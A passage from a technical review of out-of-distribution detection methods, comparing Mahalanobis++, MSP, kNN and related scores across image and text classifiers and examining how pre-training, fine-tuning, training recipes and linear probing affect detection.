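Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. The images include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes and several kinds of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. A broken camera or a covered lens can produce such images in practice.

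ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. Pre-training the ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21k did not help with these images. On the leading Vision Transformer, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one, while the Mahalanobis score rejected them all. Cosine similarity was much more reliable, failing more than one test on only seven networks.

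### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace both the uneven results and the failed unit tests to the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, vectors from such a cloud should all have nearly the same length. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

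As a result, longer feature vectors tended to get larger distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. A plain black image, for example, activates the network only weakly and produces a short vector, so the detector accepts it as ID. The Vision Transformer that had performed best on NINCO did not have this problem, because its feature lengths were close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

The correction is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

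ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The class means, the covariance and the distances then all use ĥ. On the SwinV2, this reduced FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the 95% threshold, the images wrongly rejected as OOD came from 728 of the 1,000 ID classes, up from 634. On the three networks for which Müller and Hein highlight the unit tests, the plain score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 unit tests, while the normalised score failed none.

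They then compared methods on 44 ImageNet-1k classifiers and five OOD sets:

| Method | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| kNN | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks. Its gain over the plain Mahalanobis score was larger on NINCO alone (10.9 points) than on average (7.6 points), so in-distribution contamination in the other test sets does not explain the gain. kNN also normalises feature length but did much worse, so the covariance still contributes a great deal.

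Normalisation made detection worse on three networks. Two were Vision Transformers from the training recipe that had performed best on NINCO. Their feature lengths needed no correction, and discarding them lowered performance by 2.6 and 2.9 points. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50. Normalisation thus corrects a common problem and made distance scores usable on many networks where they had failed, but it did not improve the detector that was already best in 2023.

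### The ranking in 2026

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors on a harder test. They looked for labelling errors in the ImageNet-1k validation set and found 655 images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a barb (a kind of fish) labelled "electric ray". Human annotators had accepted each image as an example of an ID class, so the images are very near OOD. They also come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector has little chance of succeeding by picking up differences in photographic style.

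Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR@95 on six of eight networks. ViM was best on one of the other two, and a method based on which neurons are active was best on the last. Normalisation made the largest difference on DINOv3, where it reduced the plain Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 from 93.0% to 74.8%. The relative version reached 64.4% on the same network, the best result of all, but the detector still accepted nearly two thirds of the OOD images.

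The lead over other methods was small. On EVA02-L, a large transformer that had the highest accuracy of the eight, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR@95 of 65.0%, compared with 66.7% for ReAct and 70.5% for MSP. With only 655 images, the standard error of each figure is nearly two points, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain. The ranking also changed with the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same network on 14 other OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ came first on seven of the 15 sets, and six other methods came first on the remaining eight. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR@95 of 16.9%. Normalised Mahalanobis scores are therefore the best default as of 2026, but they help much less when the OOD classes closely resemble the ID ones.

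### Which directions matter

All these scores define distance using only ID data. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. The features may not separate the OOD class from the ID classes, or they may separate them only in a few directions that the score does not emphasise.

They demonstrated the first failure with a small network that classified three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. A better distance formula could not have helped much with features like these, although pre-training on many images of cats and dogs might have improved them.

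Better features would not remove the second problem. Li and colleagues measured it by improving the Mahalanobis score with OOD test data, which a real detector would not have. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, they found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD test features and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. The features already held most of the information that such a classifier could use, but the ordinary score mixed it with irrelevant variation.

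The useful directions also depended on the OOD set. With one of the Vision Transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no single choice made in advance would have suited all three. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM estimate the useful directions from ID data, and on the Vision Transformers they gave little or no improvement over the plain score on ImageNet-OOD.

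Fitting the ID data more closely does not solve this either. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The fit to the ID features steadily worsened, yet AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. This seems to conflict with Müller and Hein's explanation that normalisation helps by making the features more Gaussian. Both results can be true, since normalisation also removes the distortion caused by vector length, and it did not help the ordinary ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's comparison.

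Larger networks narrow the gap slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with twelve networks, up to a very large DINOv2 transformer pre-trained on web-scale data. With that network, even a linear classifier trained on the OOD examples fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, a slight overstatement because a non-linear detector might still separate some of the remaining images. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the linear classifier on every network, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis score recovered much of the difference.

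## What pre-training adds when the whole network is fine-tuned

Distance scores depend on how a network arranges its features, which both pre-training and fine-tuning change. In a 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the combined effect by training two classifiers for each ID dataset. They trained one on the ID images alone for 100 epochs (full passes through the data). They trained the other for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k photographs shrunk to the size of the ID images, then fine-tuned all its weights on the ID images for 10 or 20 epochs. Both were Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and both used MSP as the score.

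Each pair faced eight OOD sets, ranging from random noise to photographs of scenes. Some of the AUROC results were:

| ID set | OOD set | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of all eight | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of all eight | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 48.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 75.3% |
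| Tiny ImageNet | Mean of all eight | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-21k without the ImageNet-1k classes | 72.7% | 71.7% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, pre-training helped on all eight OOD sets. The averages for the other two ID sets are misleading because most or all of the gain comes from random noise. With CIFAR-100, two kinds of noise account for 86% of the gain, and without them the mean rises only from 75.7% to 78.3%. With Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels, the whole gain comes from Gaussian noise, and without it the mean falls from 75.0% to 74.8%.

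The experiments also differ in which classes the network had already seen. For both CIFAR sets, pre-training used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 153 related to CIFAR-10. Detection improved when CIFAR-10 was the ID set. When it was the OOD set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP did not improve, even though the network had trained on more than a hundred breeds of dog. For Tiny ImageNet, the pre-training data excluded the 200 ID classes, and MSP got slightly worse on most of the photographs. MSP may therefore benefit more from familiar ID classes than from familiar OOD classes. This would make sense, because MSP measures how strongly the classifier favours one ID class. However, the evidence is weak because the three ID sets also differ in resolution and number of classes.

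Pre-training also cut the CIFAR-100 classifier's calibration error from 13.3% to 3.6%, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution stayed the same.

### Vision Transformers on the same test

Two years later, Fort and colleagues obtained a much larger gain on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. All the networks below had ImageNet-21k pre-training, followed by fine-tuning of every weight on CIFAR-100:

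| Network | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller version | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, larger version | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.7% | 98.0% | 94.3% |

ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are Vision Transformers of different sizes. BiT (Big Transfer) is a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer processes image patches without attention layers.

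These networks had the same classes in their pre-training data, so class overlap alone cannot explain the differences between them. Accuracy cannot explain them either, since the larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 but scored 8 points lower with MSP. Fort and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. But their comparison doesn't include versions of these networks trained from scratch, so the difference may partly come from the networks themselves.

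To judge how hard the task is, one of the authors did it by hand. A program displayed 20 random images at a time, and the author clicked on those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. Over 3,780 images, the author's AUROC was 95.9%, about the same as for ViT-B/16. The comparison is loose. The author knew the names of the ten OOD classes, which the detector was not given, but could only click or not click, rather than rank doubtful images as a detector does, which may have lowered the human result.

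An AUROC of 96% still leaves many errors. A hybrid of a ResNet and a Vision Transformer reached 96.2%, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images. With MSP, the figure was 37.7%. Some errors came from the datasets. The two CIFAR-10 images closest to the ID classes were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", and both animals are CIFAR-100 classes. The next closest were cars and trucks that looked like CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars.

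### How much the labels contribute

ImageNet-21k pre-training usually uses labels, so the gain could come from the labels, from the images or from both. To isolate the labels, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had learned from images alone through a self-supervised method called DINO. It was less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the supervised version, so they also stopped fine-tuning a supervised network early, at nearly the same accuracy:

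| Pre-training of ViT-B/16 | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (DINO) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| Supervised, stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Supervised, fully fine-tuned | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

At similar accuracy, the supervised network did better than the DINO network by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and 7.6 points with MSP. With DINO, MSP was only about a point above the 80.1% that Ren and colleagues reported for a CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch. The Mahalanobis score with DINO still beat the earlier best result, so self-supervised pre-training had improved the features even though MSP improved little.

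The labels may not explain the whole gap. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but the checkpoints that DINO's developers released appear to be pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. If so, the supervised network was also pre-trained on about ten times as many images and twenty times as many classes.

Self-supervised methods have also improved since 2021. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that DINOv2, a later network in the same family, performs comparably to existing methods without fine-tuning on the ID data. The DINO result is therefore a poor guide to what current self-supervised networks can do.

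In the same 2021 paper, pre-training without labels also helped with DNA. The task was to recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and flag 60 classes discovered after 2016. A transformer first learned to fill in hidden letters in DNA sequences, then was fine-tuned on the ten known classes. Compared with an earlier convolutional network, AUROC rose from 64.8% to 77.5% with the Mahalanobis score and from 65.8% to 73.5% with MSP. The pre-training data contained none of the 60 test classes but did contain 60 others discovered between 2011 and 2016. Part of the gain may come from switching to a transformer rather than from pre-training.

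### Accuracy and feature structure

Pre-training can improve detection by making the classifier more accurate on ID inputs, which helps MSP in particular. It can also give the network features that separate classes more clearly, which helps distance scores even more.

How much accuracy affects OOD detection depends on the score used. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50 and separated the ID images each network classified correctly from those it misclassified. With MSP, the average AUROC against OOD images was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. Confidence tends to be low on misclassified ID images, which makes them hard to distinguish from OOD images using MSP. The gap was much smaller with the kNN score, which averaged 89.1% and 84.0%.

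If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

AUROC = a × (AUROC for correctly classified ID images) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for misclassified ID images)

With these figures, increasing accuracy from 80% to 90% raises MSP's AUROC from 86.1% to 88.4%, even if confidence within each group stays the same. The kNN score's AUROC rises by only half a point, from 88.1% to 88.6%.

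This effect is too small to explain the Vision Transformer results. Between early stopping and full fine-tuning, the supervised network's accuracy rose by 2.2 points. By the same calculation, that should raise MSP's AUROC by about half a point, but it rose by 3.1 points. Krumpl and colleagues measured different networks, so the estimate is rough, but fine-tuning must also have improved how MSP ranks images within the two groups. Accuracy can still be a useful guide to AUROC among similar networks. Fort and colleagues found that AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy during fine-tuning, and that larger Vision Transformers fell close to the same line.

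The change in the features reverses the order of the two scores. The plain Mahalanobis score did worse than MSP on the CIFAR-100 network that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch, but better than MSP on every pre-trained image network that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned.

Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two ID classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one OOD class, automobiles. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped. A pre-trained Vision Transformer separated them even before fine-tuning, but the automobiles did not have clearly larger Mahalanobis distances. After fine-tuning, each ID class formed a tight cluster and the automobiles lay far outside both.

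A likely explanation is that pre-training develops features that distinguish automobiles from turtles, and fine-tuning then reduces the variation within each ID class, so the same gap between an automobile and the turtle mean gives a larger Mahalanobis distance. If an automobile lies 6 units from the turtle mean in a direction with a variance of 9, its distance score is 36/9 = 4. If fine-tuning shrinks the variance to 1 and leaves the automobile where it was, the score rises to 36. This works only if fine-tuning does not also move the automobile towards the turtles.

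### Pre-training data, learning rate and weight decay

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested how much these results depend on the details of training. They compared 296 Vision Transformers, with ImageNet-1k as the ID set. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1k, some were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and the rest started from CLIP. The OOD images came from NINCO and the 17 synthetic unit tests.

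ImageNet-21k pre-training gave the best detectors. Combined with the Mahalanobis score, it brought FPR@95 on NINCO below 30% for the best networks, while maximum logit gave roughly 45% to 60% with the same kind of pre-training. But small changes in fine-tuning could ruin the Mahalanobis score on the unit tests. For example, these are its results for a single pre-trained network before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning at two learning rates, which set the size of each weight update:

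| Stage | ID accuracy | FPR@95 on NINCO | FPR@95 on unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 41.9% | 71.5% |
| After, learning rate 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| After, learning rate 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 48.1% |

The two fine-tuned networks have nearly the same accuracy and do about equally well on NINCO. Only the unit tests show that one of them accepts almost half of the synthetic images as ID.

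Weight decay during pre-training, a penalty that keeps the weights small, also affected the results. Müller and Hein's detailed results include 14 ImageNet-21k networks pre-trained with the larger of two weight decay settings. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, all 14 had an FPR@95 of 1% or less on the unit tests. At the higher rate, the same 14 ranged from 27.5% to 83.1%. With the smaller weight decay, FPR@95 ranged from 0% to 57.0% even at the lower learning rate. Maximum logit had almost no trouble with the unit tests in any of these cases.

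Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the feature space a useful structure and that a small learning rate preserves it. Their later work on Mahalanobis++ traces many unit-test failures to uneven feature lengths, which may be a more specific explanation. Normalised scores may therefore depend less on the learning rate than these 2024 results imply.

Fine-tuning on the ID classes alone improved the Mahalanobis score on NINCO for every ImageNet-21k network in the detailed results, even though these networks had already trained on most of the NINCO classes. FPR@95 ranged from 38.6% to 86.8% before fine-tuning and from 28.5% to 52.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning usually helped on the unit tests too, but it made four networks worse at the higher learning rate.

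With CLIP pre-training, by contrast, the Mahalanobis score and similar methods commonly had an FPR@95 above 90% after fine-tuning, and maximum logit was the best choice. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training objective, which matches images with captions by the angle between their feature vectors, may produce a structure that does not suit these scores. Uneven vector length cannot be the whole reason, because kNN and cosine similarity ignore length and also did poorly.

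Fine-tuning may be partly responsible for the CLIP failures. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) studied pre-trained networks without fine-tuning them on the ID data. Networks that classified ID data better also detected OOD data better, with an R² of at least 0.92 (1 is a perfect linear fit). These results suggest that good OOD detection is possible with pre-trained features before fine-tuning changes them. They do not show that fine-tuning caused the CLIP failures, because the experiments also differed from Müller and Hein's in other ways.

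### Training recipes that raise accuracy but weaken detection

Higher accuracy does not always improve out-of-distribution detection, even when the type of network and the training images stay the same. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared two pretrained versions of ResNet-50 from the torchvision library. Both were trained on ImageNet-1k, but the newer one used a more elaborate training recipe.

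| ResNet-50 | ID accuracy | Maximum logit AUROC | kNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 76.2% | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Newer version | 80.9% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| Newer version, last layer retrained | 80.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% |

The newer recipe raised accuracy by almost 5 points but lowered AUROC with the maximum logit score by 10 points. AUROC with the kNN score, which does not use the logits, barely changed.

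To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch and added one ingredient of the new recipe at a time. Longer training and changes to the images alone, such as erasing random patches, had little effect. Label smoothing and mixup, which both change the labels, caused most of the damage. Label smoothing takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes, and mixup blends two training images along with their labels.

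Label smoothing limits how far the correct logit rises above the others. With 1,000 classes and the usual smoothing value of 0.1, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. Without smoothing, the target for the correct class is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

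The lower logits hurt detection because the drop is uneven: Xiong and colleagues found that both techniques reduced the maximum logit by a larger proportion on ID images than on OOD images. Suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 20 and an OOD image has 15. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 15%, they become 12 and 12.75, and the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

Most of the damage was in the last layer. When Xiong and colleagues retrained only that layer without label smoothing or mixup, the AUROC of maximum logit recovered, while accuracy fell by 0.6 points. FPR@95 did not fully recover and was 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for the older network. Fine-tuning on a new ID set also replaces the last layer, so it should remove much of this problem if the recipe leaves out both techniques.

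The larger comparison by Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern across 21 detectors. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the 76.2% of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Above that level the correlation was only −0.08, so accuracy barely predicted AUROC in either direction. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, so a detector's ranking on the standard ResNet-50 may not hold for a network trained with another recipe. All 56 networks were trained on ImageNet-1k, which was also the ID set, so these results concern training recipes and not the benefit of a broader pre-training set.

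### When fine-tuning harms detection in text

Fine-tuning helped distance scores detect new classes of image. In text, two 2023 studies found that it can also do serious harm, depending on how the new inputs differ from the ID data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared new classes from the same source with texts that had the same classes but a different style or source. They used RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained to fill in hidden words, and averaged FPR@95 over four pairs of datasets for each kind of change:

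| Score | Features | New classes | New style or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Pre-trained only | 70.7% | 29.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 33.9% | 81.0% |
| kNN | Pre-trained only | 63.9% | 28.7% |
| kNN | Fine-tuned | 32.8% | 81.0% |
| MSP | Fine-tuned | 56.9% | 88.9% |

Fine-tuning halved the error on new classes but nearly tripled it on new styles and sources. Like the SNLI sentence pairs that Li and colleagues tested, the texts in the last column are not strictly OOD, because they belong to the ID classes. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting such texts can still make sense where mistakes have serious consequences, since classifiers tend to be less accurate on them.

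Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that fine-tuning does similar harm when the OOD texts come from a new source and have new classes. With newsgroup posts as the ID set, they tested seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a virtual assistant. With RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 0% on six of them and 1.2% on the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning, the FPR@95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%. But when they split one collection of news articles into ID and OOD classes, fine-tuning reduced FPR@95 from 93.9% to 46.7%.

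The geometry of the features helps explain both results. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed all the newsgroup posts in one small region, with an average angle of 1.5 degrees between class means. Texts from another source lay outside that region and were easy to detect, but a new class from the same source fell inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the average angle was 91 degrees. The ID classes formed separate clusters, which made new classes from the same source easier to detect. But the clusters were spread across a much larger space, and texts from other sources often landed between them.

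Chen and colleagues tested what information fine-tuning removes. In one test, the ID set was short film reviews, averaging 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the new style was reviews averaging 230 tokens. At several points during fine-tuning, they trained simple classifiers on the feature vectors to predict a text's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. These predictions became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, and AUROC on the long reviews also fell. Length is a poor predictor of whether a review is positive, so fine-tuning for sentiment does not reward the network for keeping that information. Some of these tests are also easy. In this one, a simple word count would separate most of the reviews.

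The text result holds only partly for images. As with new classes from the same source in text, fine-tuning helps detect CIFAR-10 and NINCO, whose pictures look much like the ID images. But it also often helps with plain colours and noise, which are closer to a new source. In Müller and Hein's detailed results, ImageNet-21k networks without fine-tuning accepted between 46.3% and 99.9% of the unit-test images, and careful fine-tuning often reduced this to almost zero. The text results might instead suggest that pre-trained features would detect such images easily.

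For text, stopping fine-tuning early can limit the harm to OOD detection. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Another option is to keep the original network alongside the fine-tuned one. Chen and colleagues put the Mahalanobis scores from both on a common scale and averaged them, which lowered average FPR@95 by 8.1 points compared with the best earlier method. Training only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, but Uppaal and colleagues found that it made a much weaker classifier, with 61% ID accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

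## Familiar classes when only the last layer is trained

Linear probing leaves the pre-trained features unchanged, including any that respond to classes the detector should flag. In the most direct study of familiar OOD data so far, Miyai and colleagues froze networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, trained a new last layer on a smaller ID set, and tested whether the resulting classifiers could flag held-out ImageNet photographs.

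The networks were ResNet-50s and small Vision Transformers (ViT-S) of similar size. One of each type was trained with ImageNet labels. The others were trained on the same images with self-supervised methods, using BYOL, SwAV or MoCo v2 for the ResNets and iBOT or DINO for the transformers. Broadly, these methods train a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same image. The comparison excludes masked autoencoders because their features classify poorly under linear probing.

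The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). The familiar OOD images came from two ImageNet selections, ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, minus the classes that matched the ID set. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, 13 ImageNet-30 classes remained, including acorn, toaster and revolver. Most tests used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, so differences of a point or two in AUROC mean little.

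### Confidence on held-out ImageNet photographs

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and MSP as the score, the AUROC results were:

| Network | Pre-training | ID accuracy | CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar) | ImageNet-30 (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
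| ViT-S | Supervised | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The networks' detection scores are within seven points of each other on CIFAR-10 images, but range from good to chance on ImageNet images. ID accuracy does not predict how the networks rank at detection, since iBOT produced the most accurate classifier and one of the worst detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the gaps are smaller but still large. The supervised ResNet-50 scores 95.8% against 69.4% for MoCo v2, and the supervised ViT-S scores 98.2% against 80.0% for DINO.

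These networks differ in more than their use of labels. The supervised ones were trained with recent recipes that include heavy image augmentation, and the self-supervised ones were trained for 200 to 800 epochs. The comparison uses available checkpoints, so some of the spread among the self-supervised methods may come from training length.

Other scores computed from the classifier did not rescue MoCo v2. These are the AUROC values for the ResNet-50s with CIFAR-100 as ID and ImageNet-30 as OOD:

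| Score | Supervised | SwAV | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.0% | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Maximum logit | 89.1% | 74.1% | 35.8% |
| Energy | 90.4% | 73.8% | 34.9% |
| ReAct | 91.2% | 77.2% | 41.0% |
| GradNorm | 82.5% | 64.8% | 17.2% |
| DICE | 98.7% | 96.7% | 63.7% |

With the energy score, MoCo v2 did worse than guessing, because the ImageNet photograph scored higher than the CIFAR-100 picture in about 65% of pairs. The overall level of the logits, which MSP discards, tended to be higher for the out-of-distribution ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that sharp photographs activate the network more strongly than enlarged CIFAR pictures do, although Miyai and colleagues did not measure this.

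DICE computes the energy after removing the weights that contribute least to the logits. It nearly solved the problem for SwAV but left MoCo v2 at 63.7%. Replacing the single linear layer with a three-layer network did not help. MoCo v2 stayed at 49.1% with MSP, and the supervised network fell to 72.2%.

CLIP also detected OOD images poorly after linear probing. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, a CLIP ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 68.0% on ImageNet-30. A supervised network with the same architecture and slightly lower ID accuracy had 93.4%. OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images instead of 400 million, reached 73.5%.

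### Tight clusters and scattered features

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly images of a familiar class cluster in feature space. Supervised pre-training pulls images of the same class together, so the acorn images form a tight cluster outside the regions that the new layer confidently assigns to ID classes. Self-supervised pre-training uses no labels, so the acorn images scatter and some fall inside those regions.

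The paper supports this with a drawing of the two situations, not a plot of real features. Its confidence histograms for CIFAR-10 show that all the networks were about equally confident on ID images, but the self-supervised ones were much more confident than the others on ImageNet-30. The histograms therefore trace the failure to the OOD images, but they don't show whether the features form clusters. A simple, direct test would be to train a linear classifier to distinguish the ImageNet-30 classes on each set of frozen features and check whether its accuracy predicts the AUROC.

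There is also a gap in the argument. Take a classifier with two ID classes and write g for the difference between their logits, so that MSP = 1/(1 + e^(−|g|)). Suppose an OOD class has five images:

| Arrangement of the OOD class | Values of g | Average MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Tight, near the boundary | −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Scattered around the boundary | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0.85 |
| Tight, inside an ID region | 3.6, 3.8, 4, 4.2, 4.4 | 0.98 |

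Scattering a class's features raises confidence when the class is centred on the decision boundary, as the explanation requires. But a tight cluster inside an ID region is harder to detect as OOD than a scattered one, so something must also keep the familiar clusters away from the ID regions.

Supervised training may supply that as well. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe how the features of a well-trained classifier tend towards a symmetric arrangement in which each class mean lines up with its own weight vector. If ImageNet pre-training gives acorns their own direction, a last layer trained on CIFAR will probably give that direction little weight, so an acorn will produce small logits for every ID class. This is a conjecture, but it fits the supervised results better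 than tightness alone.

Their measurements on newer networks address part of the question. They trained 40 linear probes on frozen DINOv2 and CLIP features and measured the mismatch between class means and classifier weights, where zero is perfect alignment. The average mismatch ranged from 0.61 to 1.29, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13, a convolutional network. The self-supervised features were therefore far from perfect alignment, but so were fine-tuned Vision Transformers, which scored 0.85 to 1.27. All these figures also describe ID classes, whereas the explanation concerns OOD classes.

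Stronger separation in pre-training does not always improve detection, either. In *Large Class Separation is not what you need*, Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ImageNet-1k to judge whether two images show the same class, then used them without fine-tuning to detect new classes in other datasets. The loss functions that pushed "same" and "different" pairs furthest apart generally gave the lowest AUROC. These losses separate two kinds of pair rather than individual classes, so the result does not contradict the cluster account.

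### kNN on the frozen features

If the trouble lies in the new layer's decision regions, a detector can avoid it by ignoring that layer. Miyai and colleagues applied the kNN score to the frozen features directly. Results for two of the ResNet-50s, in AUROC:

| ID set | OOD set | Supervised, MSP | Supervised, kNN | MoCo v2, MSP | MoCo v2, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
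| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Food-101 | ImageNet-30 | 93.6% | 99.9% | 68.7% | 99.8% |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet-20-O | 97.5% | 97.9% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 77.0% |

Every kind of network achieves perfect detection in the first two rows, which is suspicious because it suggests a very easy cue. The enlarged CIFAR pictures are blurry and the ImageNet photographs are not, so a detector could reach 100% by telling smooth pictures from sharp ones, without recognizing the objects in them.

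Differences in resizing can be a strong cue for OOD detection. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Heng and colleagues tested a generative model on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a set of face photographs. Its AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead. The resizing method can also be a cue. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that popular benchmarks had resized their OOD images in a way that left them grainier than the ID images.

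In the last row of the table, blur can't serve as a cue because both CIFAR sets are equally blurry. There, kNN scored 3 to 8 points lower than MSP across the four ResNet-50s, and the Mahalanobis score fell from 100% on ImageNet-30 to between 73% and 77%. CIFAR-100 classes are probably also closer to CIFAR-10 than ImageNet-30 classes such as acorns and toasters are, which may explain some of the drop.

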